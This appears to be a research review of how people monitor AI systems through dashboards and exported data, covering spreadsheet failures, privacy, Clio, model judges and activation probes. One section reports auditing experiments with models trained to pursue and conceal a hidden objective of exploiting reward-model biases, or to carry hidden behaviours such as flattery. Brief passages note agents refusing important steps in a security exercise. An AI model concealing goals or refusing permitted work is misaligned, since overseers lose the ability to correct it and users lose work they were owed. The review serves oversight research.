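Users also export data to check it themselves. For *Untidy Data* (2021), Bartram, Correll and Tory asked 12 people without formal training in analytics to demonstrate a recent task with their own data. Most got their data from a system with visual displays, such as Google Analytics, but still moved it into a spreadsheet. Eleven talked about verifying the data, often by "eyeballing" the rows. A district health officer explained that two reports from one facility in the same month meant something was wrong. Someone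 reading a list of facilities can spot the extra report, but a district-level chart would show only a slightly inflated total.

Participants also wanted to see how a figure was calculated. One charity director built a summary table cell by cell, though the spreadsheet could have generated it, because the formulas showed which numbers went into each total. Bartram and colleagues conclude that people who can't reach the underlying data in one tool will switch to another where they can. Some participants had answered an invitation to people who handled their data directly, so the study provides little evidence of how common the habit is.

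People are often content with a dashboard when it answers their question. Tory and colleagues found that dashboards worked well for quick monitoring and looking up a fact. He, Kouabenan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Data-Driven Decision-Making in HIV Care*, spoke to 26 current and potential users of two dashboards in Côte d'Ivoire. The dashboards showed laboratory data, such as the number of HIV tests and how long results took, and users could split most charts by month, region or laboratory. Participants found them simpler than other analytical tools. But some organisations also needed clinical data, which they exported from patients' electronic records into Excel.

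### Why nobody fixes the dashboard

Some users export data to Excel every week because the dashboard lacks a filter and they can't easily get one added. Dustin lacked the time, skill and permission to add one himself. He could ask the people who ran the dashboard, but his gym belonged to an aerospace company, where it was not a priority. Wade, a programme manager, said he would "beg and beg" and might get a change six months later. The analysts complained that small requests swamped them.

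Learning to use the dashboard better also takes time. Miguel wanted to learn, but when he spoke to the researchers at half past five, he still had two or three hours of work left. An analyst at a non-profit told Bartram and colleagues that learning SQL, a language for querying databases, would make the job easier, but that "everything's always on fire".

Exporting can be the sensible choice for an individual user. Suppose a weekly export takes 20 minutes, and ten hours of training would cut that to five. The user would need 40 weeks to recover the time spent on training. But if 30 people do the same export, a developer who spends ten hours adding the missing feature could save them a combined seven and a half hours a week. The organisation may never notice this because each person sees only their own 20 minutes.

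People can end up working outside a dashboard that has the data they need because a supervisor wants them to or because they are used to other tools. Amy, a manager in education, assembled reports by hand in Excel and Word, although a dashboard contained the same data, because her supervisor wanted them that way. She started to change the process only when the supervisor took two months of medical leave. *A case study of multi-modal, multi-institutional data management* (2023) describes a group of materials scientists who got a shared dashboard three years into a four-and-a-half-year project. By then they all had their own ways of plotting data in Python, Excel or the program Origin, and some hesitated to give these up.

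Some users can't export their data in bulk. LangSmith, LangChain's tool for monitoring AI agents, has a bulk export feature for traces, which record the steps of an agent's work. Customers who signed up after 3 August 2026 can use it only on the Enterprise plan, and earlier customers on the Plus plan will lose it on 1 February 2027. A small company may therefore have to copy records by hand or rely on the dashboard.

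### The same tasks in AI monitoring

Nobody seems to have repeated Tory and colleagues' study with people who oversee AI systems. We are inferring that these people export data for the same reasons, but their tasks are similar, and interviews with engineers and radiologists provide direct evidence about some of them.

Some users export the data because they need to check single decisions. An overseer who suspects that a chatbot gives bad refund advice, for example, has to read its answers. One of the analysts described a similar task, a sales-tax audit in which a client had to classify the records line by line. *LLM Comparator* (2024) reports that developers at Google who compared the answers of two language models typically loaded the results into a spreadsheet, with one row per prompt, and read the answers with unusually high or low scores. Spreadsheets are awkward for long texts, and the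 developers had to switch to a notebook or another tool to calculate figures such as average length. They were testing models rather than monitoring live ones, but someone reading a chatbot's log would face much the same problem.

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) interviewed engineers who ran machine-learning models in live use. At one company, three people went through a queue of failed predictions every week. An engineer at another company argued that people investigate more when specific examples are easier to look at. The engineers tracked live metrics through dashboards or by querying the data themselves, but Shankar and Garcia do not report how often they did each.

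Users may export data to compare an AI system's outputs with later outcomes, which are often missing from its dashboard. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* gives an example from Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. In the last two months of 2020, the hospital's image archive held the AI's results, while a separate information system held the radiologists' reports. Only patient numbers linked the two, and a patient with two X-rays could have two results and two reports. The researchers therefore exported the reports and wrote an algorithm to match them to the results. They then used a simple rule based on standard wording to decide whether each report described an abnormal scan.

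Only after this work could they calculate the system's F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision means the same as positive predictive value, and recall the same as sensitivity. The score was 0.653 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on 6,285 studies. Part of the shortfall could come from the matching, since a correct AI result can look like an error when it is paired with the wrong report. A dashboard could run the same calculation every night, but someone would first have to link the two systems.

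Radiologists still do much of their AI monitoring by hand. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. The most common method was to compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiology reports. Automated methods were much rarer. Some vendors had no meaningful way to monitor their own tools, and slow approval for data sharing made it harder for vendors to help.

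Most of the projects had not reached full clinical use, so monitoring in routine use may differ. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16 participants. The manual comparison is also far from universal. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

A dashboard can only split results into subgroups using the fields its designer included. If those don't include applicants' first language, someone who wants to compare a hiring system's scores by language may have to take that information from another file or work it out from free text. A charity director in Bartram and colleagues' study had a similar problem with a survey in which people described their gender in their own words. A search for answers ending in "man" also picked up "Woman", so the director moved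 those answers by hand.

The engineers in Shankar and Garcia's study regularly divided data by customer group to diagnose faults, find common types of failure and check for bias. Most faults were peculiar to one system and hard to anticipate, so a dashboard designer can't prepare a filter for every one. For example, one engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes from the text for a language model, and another found that the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted.

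Choosing an alert threshold is much like Dustin's forecast. A chart of weekly alerts shows what happens at the current threshold. To find out how many real faults a stricter one would have missed, an overseer has to apply it to the score and true outcome of each past case. That can't be done on a screen that shows only totals, so the overseer exports the records to a spreadsheet, where the calculation is easy.

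**Preparing an incident report.** Like Miguel's summary, an incident report combines figures with an explanation for people who weren't there. Some of the engineers Shankar and Garcia interviewed took turns being on call for one or two weeks and wrote up the major problems and repairs at the end of each shift. The study does not describe where they wrote these reports, but a live dashboard is poorly suited to this because its charts keep changing and old records may disappear. Google Cloud's *Trace data exports overview* gives the default 30-day retention limit as one reason to export traces from ordinary software. The researchers in the NHS radiology study lost some of their data because of the same limit.

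The most recent interviews, reported in *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), also show the appeal of notebooks. The 13 machine-learning practitioners interviewed, all in Europe, worked on teams that used dashboards and automatic alerts, including one that went off when a system approved fewer insurance claims than usual. But practitioners stressed that someone still had to compare the predictions with those of previous weeks to catch a gradual decline. They found it easier to trace faults in notebooks, where they could inspect the data after each step. Two of them kept the same file as both a notebook for investigation and a script for the live system.

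The practitioners were comparing notebooks with ordinary programming tools, which weakens this evidence against dashboards. Shome and colleagues also describe one participant's team that could not have exported anything, because its client data was so sensitive that it stored no information at all. Teams in that position have to rely on indirect signs such as user feedback.

Software companies seem to expect customers to want exports. LangChain's *Bulk data export from LangSmith for offline analysis* recommends combining traces with other data to study performance, data quality and costs. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports researchers' views on a planned system for experiments with teams of people and AI. The researchers agreed most strongly that it should export data to Excel, text files and databases, and were fairly indifferent to built-in charts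 and analysis. But researchers are used to analysing data themselves, and other users, such as ward managers, might well prefer the charts.

No study appears to have measured how often overseers of AI systems export records, or how many investigations they complete without leaving the dashboard. There is even less evidence on security and compliance teams. Export features let these teams send AI logs to their own systems, but that isn't evidence of how many do.

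### Three behaviours that people call bypassing

An engineer who exports insurance claims to find the cause of an alert is using the dashboard as intended. The alert flagged a possible fault, and investigating it requires more detail than a summary provides.

Other users export the same table every Monday because the dashboard lacks something they need, as it did for Maria's users. They may still be monitoring the system carefully, but in a spreadsheet that nobody else can see.

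Other people never open the dashboard at all. The best figures come from dashboards that show doctors data about their own practice, not from AI monitoring. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards as audit and feedback tools in primary care* cites a trial in which only 28% of clinicians offered a dashboard used it even once. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* adds that the trial lasted nine months. Clinicians who used the dashboard prescribed less for respiratory infections than the control group (42% compared with 50%). The difference may reflect who chose to look more than the dashboard's effect, since careful prescribers may also be more curious about their own figures.

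Tory and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't interview people who had given up on dashboards entirely. In *Living Dashboards* (2026), dashboard creators attribute lack of use to poor design, unreliable data and a lack of training, and one says that some users don't know a dashboard exists. Only a few creators gave these explanations, and users might name other reasons, such as having no time or no authority to act on the charts.

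Visit counts alone can't separate these behaviours. In another trial in the same review of clinical dashboards, 40 people opened a dashboard 104 times in February, but in April only 30 people opened it, 55 times in total. Some of the missing users may have lost interest, while others may have had the figures they needed in a file. A person who opens a dashboard only to download the data counts as a regular visitor. LangSmith can also export traces on a schedule, so an engineer could study them every day without opening the dashboard, and the visit log would show the same absence of visits as if the engineer had stopped monitoring the agent.

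## Does working from exported data weaken oversight or strengthen it?

An engineer who studies an agent's exported traces every day may catch faults that the charts don't show, or may miss an alert that everyone else has seen. No study seems to have compared how many faults two similar teams catch when one works from exports and the other from the live dashboard. The available evidence is indirect and comes from arithmetic about delays, spreadsheet failures in other fields, and experiments in which auditors searched AI models for hidden faults.

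### What an exported copy lacks

An exported file stops changing when someone saves it. Suppose a fault starts at a random time and an overseer exports the records once a week. If the first look always finds the fault, the average delay is half a week, or 3.5 days. Control Tower's Monday-and-Thursday check takes about 1.8 days under the same assumption. At 80,000 model calls a day, the weekly export lets through

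3.5 × 80,000 = 280,000 calls

before anyone sees the fault, about twice as many as the 143,000 of the twice-weekly check. Each day that the exported file sits unread adds another 80,000.

Alerts run on the live records, not on data exported to a spreadsheet. An analyst working in the spreadsheet will still receive alerts sent by email, but won't see warnings that appear only on the dashboard. The analyst's own checks can also miss new problems, because a cell set to turn red when the error rate passes 5% does so only after someone has pasted in new data.

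Analysts working from separate copies of the same data can also get different results. Suppose three analysts export the same 1,000 chatbot conversations, 50 of which contain a wrong answer. The first reports an error rate of 5%. The second leaves out 200 conversations that customers abandoned, two of which contained errors, and gets 48/800, or 6%. The third counts individual answers rather than conversations, finds 60 wrong ones among 4,000, and reports 1.5%. All three calculations are correct, but if the company has agreed to investigate any rate above 4%, only the first two results would lead to an investigation.

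A dashboard that calculates the rate once for everybody avoids this argument, though everybody may then share a bad definition. The problem can also start before anyone exports data. A participant in the NIST workshops complained to Rao and colleagues that "non-standardized logic for generating metrics" made it hard to build common monitoring tools.

Repairs don't reach old exported copies either. After the Control Tower team restored the missing troponin results, a spreadsheet built on the old laboratory code would still have shown a fall in tests, and its user might have reported a fault that had already been fixed.

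Finally, private copies make it hard to tell who has reviewed what. Suppose two reviewers each export the same list of 500 flagged cases and check 250 at random. Together they report 500 checks, which sounds like full coverage, but on average they will have checked 125 cases twice and missed 125. A shared queue that marks each case as done would prevent this. It would also keep a record for auditors, while a file on a laptop usually leaves them no record once its owner has changed jobs.

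### Privacy against access to records

A monitoring platform can restrict who reads a record and delete it after 30 days, but neither control affects a copy that someone has already exported.

One of the NIST participants asked whether teams could judge a system's reliability from its logs "in a privacy preserving manner". The research that Rao and colleagues collected gives several reasons this is difficult. People tell therapy apps things they would tell few others. Removing names doesn't make logs anonymous, because the times and details of an AI agent's actions can be enough to identify its user. Software that searches for personal details also misses much of what people would most want to keep private, such as the sexually explicit stories some write with chatbots.

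A few ordinary fields can be enough to identify people in exported data. Suppose a hospital exports a week's 400 chest X-rays, with each patient's clinic, sex and age in years. Five clinics, two sexes and 80 ages make 800 combinations. If patients were spread evenly, about 61% would have a combination no one else shared, and a colleague who knew that a neighbour had visited that week could probably find the neighbour's result. Real patients cluster at certain ages, so the true share would be lower. Replacing exact ages with four age bands leaves 40 combinations with about ten patients in each, so almost no one would have a unique combination.

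The analyst can still compare clinics but can no longer see a fault that affects only newborns, because newborns are now grouped with others in the youngest age band. Removing the clinic field as well would protect patients better, but it would also hide the faulty scanner in the earlier subgroup example. The fields that identify people are often the same ones needed to find a fault in how the system treats them. Rao and colleagues quote a term for this, "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", from work on analysing chatbot conversations.

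Outside reviewers face the strictest limits. An organisation may not be legally allowed to share logs containing personal data without people's consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. These rules protect people, but they also keep records from the reviewers who have the least reason to accept a company's own figures. Strict limits can also hinder a company's own staff. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's engineers couldn't read many of the conversations behind users' complaints.

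Letting analysts work on records inside the controlled store removes much of the conflict between analysis and privacy, because no copies leave the store and the system can log who opened each record. It leaves open whether employees should read sensitive records, such as a stranger's therapy session, at all.

### Two spreadsheet failures outside AI

Two well-documented failures show the risks of passing important figures through spreadsheets. Neither involved AI monitoring or began with a user giving up on a dashboard, so they are evidence about spreadsheets rather than the habit of exporting data.

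In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion in the trading scandal known as the London Whale. The office had a new model for calculating value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in twenty. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* draws on the report of the bank's own task force, which found that the model ran through a series of spreadsheets and that staff had to copy and paste figures by hand from one to the next.

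The task force also found a wrong formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is

10 / 105 ≈ 9.5%,

and the spreadsheet would have given

10 / 210 ≈ 4.8%.

Every movement looked half its real size, so the portfolio looked safer than it was. An error like this is hard to notice from the result alone, because 4.8% is a believable figure.

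The spreadsheets explain at most part of the loss. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, lists better governance of models as only one of many remedies, alongside changes to the office's management and risk controls. A review committee of the bank's board agreed with the substance of the task force's report. But both reviews were internal, and the bank warns in the notice that regulators might see the facts differently.

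The second case caused a delay rather than a financial loss. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) disclosed that England's daily figures had left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. The fault was in the process that loaded positive laboratory results into the reporting dashboards.

Press reports blamed an old spreadsheet format with too few rows, and a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask about it. The government replied that the format was not the cause. It said that as testing grew, some of the Excel files used in the transfer exceeded a size limit, and the system did not upload them.

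All of these people had received their test results. But the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, told the House of Commons in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that the cases had not reached the contact tracing system either, so tracers did not know to ask these people whom they had met. According to the debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Update* (2020), tracers had contacted 51% of them by 9 a.m. on 5 October. They had not yet contacted the other 7,800 or so, some of whose cases had gone missing more than a week earlier.

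Hancock also argued that the error had not affected decisions about local restrictions. City A.M.'s *Matt Hancock* reports him saying that the missing cases were spread fairly evenly, so the map still showed which areas were worst hit, even though the case counts were too low. That may well be true, but the error still delayed tracing.

This failure is a warning about dashboards as much as about spreadsheets. It occurred in an automatic transfer between the laboratories and the dashboard, so even people who never exported anything and checked the official dashboard every day saw figures that were too low. Comparing the number of results the laboratories sent with the number the central system loaded would have exposed the gap on the first day, and that comparison needs records from outside the dashboard.

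### Faults that only the records reveal

One argument for exporting data is that averages can hide faults that affect a small group. When accuracy falls sharply for 4% of patients, the overall figure barely moves, but an analyst who sorts the exported records by clinic can see the fault at once. Sorting the records matters more than reading them one by one. Anthropic's misrouting bug, for example, at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Someone picking records at random would have needed 373 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have had to recognise it as part of a pattern.

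Independent analysts can also test whether a vendor has chosen a flattering metric. Tuttle and colleagues could expose the weakness of the usual measure for Epic's sepsis model only because they had every score the model produced. A hospital with only the summary figure could not have discovered this weakness.

One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Others pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that some companies have reasons to withhold unfavourable findings. Participants also named two ways in which even honest monitoring goes wrong. One is the streetlight effect, in which people look where data are easy to get. A dashboard full of convenient metrics encourages this. The other is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value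 once people work towards it, as happened with thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI. A metric that an outsider calculates afterwards is harder to game, since the developer didn't know to aim for it.

Other questions, such as how many patients the missing troponin results affected, arise only after something has gone wrong, so no designer could have prepared a dashboard panel for them.

A better look can even make up for a slower one. The delay example assumed that the first look always finds the fault. Suppose instead that a weekly session with exported records catches it 90% of the time, while a quick check of the dashboard catches it 30% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. The average delay for the weekly export is then

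3.5 + 7 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 4.3 days,

where 0.1/0.9 is the average number of failed sessions before one succeeds. For the Monday-and-Thursday check, the delay rises to about 9.9 days. The quick check would have to catch the fault about 58% of the time to be as fast as the weekly session. If the dashboard has no metric that would expose the fault, checking it more often won't help at all.

The percentages are invented. The dashboard would probably be better for catching a broken data feed, because a line that drops to zero is hard to miss, but the records are better for finding a fault confined to one clinic or one kind of question.

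### The search for a hidden objective

The closest thing to a direct test of the value of data access is an audit, which is a single, intensive investigation rather than routine monitoring. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. They then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals or analysing its training data.

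Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed, but it also couldn't examine the model's internals, so it is unclear how much of its failure came from the missing data. One team is also a very small sample. The successful teams used training data, whereas overseers mostly export logs of live use. A hospital that buys a model, for example, will rarely see what the vendor trained it on.

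People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that played it many times. Each agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internals. The agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and the researchers identified the tools for searching the training data and reading the internals as key. Most attempts failed even with this access, partly because the agents became fixed on an early hypothesis. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, so the result may be unrepresentative.

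Later work gives more reason to doubt that access is enough. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator examined 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best of the 13 set-ups, which did not read the model's internals, reached 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and gave the investigator all the results. Without the second model, the same technique was no better than chat.

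In another set-up, closer to working from an export, the investigator received summaries of 50 saved conversations with the target model and could open the full transcripts. Its overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. It got much better at spotting models that deferred too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting an unusual concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). The conversations came from a standard set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage, that was not designed to cover all 14 behaviours. Exported records can mislead an analyst in the same way, by drawing attention to whatever they happen to contain.

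Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why useful tools didn't help: the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell relevant evidence from irrelevant, or had the evidence and didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A person facing a spreadsheet of 80,000 rows could fail in any of these ways. But none of the 13 set-ups included a search of the training data, so the results don't contradict the earlier finding that such data helped.

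### Whether the findings return to the shared record

In Anthropic's experiment, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 42% when the researchers ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings. Part of the gain must come from having more attempts, since even four independent attempts at 13% give a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. But one success among four is of little use if the four analysts keep separate files, because nobody can compare the right answer with the three wrong ones.

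Suppose an analyst exports a week of a chatbot's answers and finds that it quotes the wrong refund period to customers who write in Spanish. She could record the fault where the whole team can see it, with the conversations, the filter she used and the date of the export. An engineer could then correct the chatbot's instructions, and the team could add a chart of errors by language. If the same fault later appeared in Portuguese, the chart would show it without anyone repeating her export.

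She could instead put the finding on a slide for her manager and do nothing more with it. The dashboard's average would still look healthy, her colleagues would go on trusting it, and whoever met the Portuguese version would have to start from scratch. Her analysis would be equally good in both cases, but it would improve other people's oversight only in the first.

Working from exported data weakens oversight most when it replaces live checks for fast-moving faults, such as a broken data feed. It helps most when an analyst is looking for something that no dashboard panel shows and someone is still answering live alerts. Even then, the organisation gains little unless other people can find the result and repeat the analysis. The Control Tower team's emails about every shift partly met this need, though email is a poor way to archive results.

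## Can automated summaries or readings of a model's internals show overseers more?

Reading exported records can reveal faults that averages hide, but language models produce far more text than anyone can read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) assumes an average of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, per conversation when it estimates the cost of analysing conversations with Anthropic's Claude. One person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100,000 such conversations, which is two and a half years of full-time work. AI agents add to the problem. Runs in *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks for testing agents, last 12 to 24 hours.

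Text is also hard to reduce to a few numbers. A keyword search finds only wording that someone thought to search for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes agents that scored unexpectedly low on a security exercise. Transcripts showed that several had declined important steps, but models phrased their refusals in many ways, some without any obvious keyword. Rao and colleagues note that the tools for monitoring traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what newer systems need, and they list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

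Developers therefore have other models read the text and report on it, or they measure the activity inside a model while it writes.

### How Clio turns conversations into a map

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024. It uses Claude to sort conversations by subject, so that analysts can see patterns without reading what people wrote:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Ordinary code works out simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
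2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and groups the answers that lie close together.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Claude arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. An analyst explores the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by language or by how often Claude refused a request.

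Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

Four measures protect users' privacy. Claude leaves private details out of its summary of each conversation and out of the group descriptions. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A model did this grading too, but it had correctly graded about 98% of 1,237 prepared examples.

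To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it placed 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing harmful conversations. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out.

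Clio's best results came from patterns that no single conversation would have revealed. It found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's existing safety classifiers, which often flagged advice on CVs and failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

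For this safety work, however, Anthropic turned off two of Clio's four privacy measures, so Clio kept small groups of conversations and skipped the final privacy check. A few authorised staff could also trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. The strongest evidence for Clio as an oversight tool therefore comes from a less private version than the one Anthropic uses for research.

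The research version of Clio can't show rare faults. If it analyses 250,000 conversations and discards groups smaller than 50, a fault can appear under its own title only if it affects at least 50 conversations (0.02%) and Clio groups them together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio will miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. They treat its output as leads for further investigation.

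### What happened when outsiders used it

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 the company let three outside teams use it, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received categories and percentages but never the conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, though that result depends on what Claude classified as consequential.

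A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong categories, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams instead practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

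Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the results can mislead. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. It also tends to choose the most negative interpretation, partly because its instructions favour labels that clearly describe harm. It may put a correct answer given without hedging under "overconfidence". About 10% of conversations cover several topics but appear in only one group, and two runs on the same data produce different groups.

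Because of these problems, if a dashboard showed the "overconfidence" group doubling from one month to the next, an overseer couldn't tell whether Claude had become more overconfident or had only sorted the conversations differently. Anthropic advises researchers to offer Claude a "nothing notable" option, and to use fixed categories when measuring how common something is. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. The original tests did not cover questions about the user's feelings or the model's behaviour, and overseers would often want to ask about behaviour.

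The evidence on privacy is mixed. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published groups and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that personal details from invented medical chats can leak through the layers of protection in a local copy of Clio.

### When one model grades another

Clio describes what a collection of conversations contains. Many teams find the bad answers with a judge, a model that grades each output against written criteria. People can then review the outputs that fail. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) used a judge because annotating 800 agent runs by hand would have cost too much. The judge could open the agent's code, data and logs, and it had to cite evidence, such as a line number, for every fault it reported, which makes its reports much easier for a person to check.

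In published tests, judges differ in how often they err and in which direction. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, including some that lacked detail. If wrong answers were rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of its rejections.

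Other judges are too lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether four models could recognise answers that violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm, a ratio that fell to about five when the prompt included examples. Fanar's safety filter also often blocked it from judging the violating answers. A dashboard that counted only graded answers would omit those answers and make the system look safer than it was.

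Even a judge that detects a fault may have no way to report it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each, and people reviewed the transcripts. The automatic checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch, and none of the 23 defects in another.

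The judge had detected much more than this suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But its form had only three scores: whether the agent understood the request, whether it used the brand's tone, and whether it personalised the reply. The judge put 113 of the 114 notes under tone. In one scenario, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming the order, and the judge put that under tone too.

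A low score had no effect anyway, because the check that could fail a conversation responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. As Zhang and colleagues recognise, the problem was mainly that the judge's findings were not passed on. This would be fairly easy to fix by adding the missing categories, connecting them to the check and having someone read the notes. Reading them would still take time, since more than half of the conversations had a note.

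Finding the step where an agent went wrong is harder than grading a single reply. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) compared an automated failure analyser with four other models on 20 failed runs of a financial research agent. The analyser agreed with each of the other models on the decisive event in only 6 or 7 runs, while any two of the other four agreed in 9 to 12. Because no human judged the runs, these figures measure how much the models disagreed but not which of them was right.

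The analyser's advice also varied. Over twelve calls about the same failure, using two underlying models, it located the necessary fix in four different parts of the system. If a dashboard used this output to chart the causes of failure, some of the changes on the chart would come from the analyser's inconsistent advice.

### Asking a dashboard a question in plain language

A tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries could spare people from exporting data when a dashboard lacks the filter or grouping they need. Someone could type "show last week's complaints by language" instead of waiting six months for a developer to add that view.

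In *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns plain-language requests into dashboards on one company's data platform. A language model finds the right tables, writes an SQL query and designs the charts. Ordinary software limits the model to reading data, prompts the user to approve each query, and tests the finished dashboard.

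The tool fully passed six of eight tasks on finding and querying data. In the other two, the query answered the question but returned the wrong set of columns. The tool also built all four single-chart dashboards and a two-chart dashboard, and revised an existing one. It failed on a dashboard with adjustable settings because it ran out of steps. Wu and colleagues point out that samples this small can't establish how reliable the tool is. They did not test it with users or compare it with building a dashboard by hand, and the data did not come from AI monitoring.

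A wrong answer from such a tool may look like a right one. The answer depends on what the tool counts, just as the three analysts' different error rates depended on what they counted, and the person asking may not realise that there were other options. Wu and colleagues' tool keeps the query with each chart, which helps people who can read SQL. But the tool is meant partly for people who can't, and their approval of a query is a weak safeguard. A plain sentence next to the chart, such as "excludes conversations that the customer abandoned", would help them more.

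A database query can count refund conversations, but it can count the ones with bad advice only if somebody has already marked them. If a judge did the marking, the count will reflect the judge's mistakes as well as any in the query. The tool also wouldn't have helped the art seller whose cash sales were in her own records.

### Gauges connected to the inside of a model

While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to recognise a property from these numbers. The most basic kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

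p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. The result can drive a gauge on a screen.

In a 2023 essay, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg suggested showing such readings to ordinary users. They thought the chatbot's model of the user and its model of itself would often be important to show. Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built a dashboard showing the user model for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It displays the chatbot's apparent assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and social class, each with a percentage. Users can also set a value and see how the answer changes.

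The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, and the probe took as input the 5,120 activations at the last word of that sentence. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six exchanges, the display matched the age, gender and education they had reported 78% of the time. Averaged over all exchanges, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

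The gauge is supposed to show what the chatbot assumes about the user, whether or not that is true, so this 78% doesn't quite measure its accuracy. One man saw on the gauge that the chatbot took him for a woman, and the gauge was probably right about the assumption, since the chatbot was recommending dresses. The better test of the gauge is whether changing the assumption changes the answers. The researchers shifted the activations directly, using a second set of probes trained for this purpose, and GPT-4 correctly identified which assumption lay behind each answer in 93% to 100% of the resulting pairs. When they set the chatbot's assumption about the user's social class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

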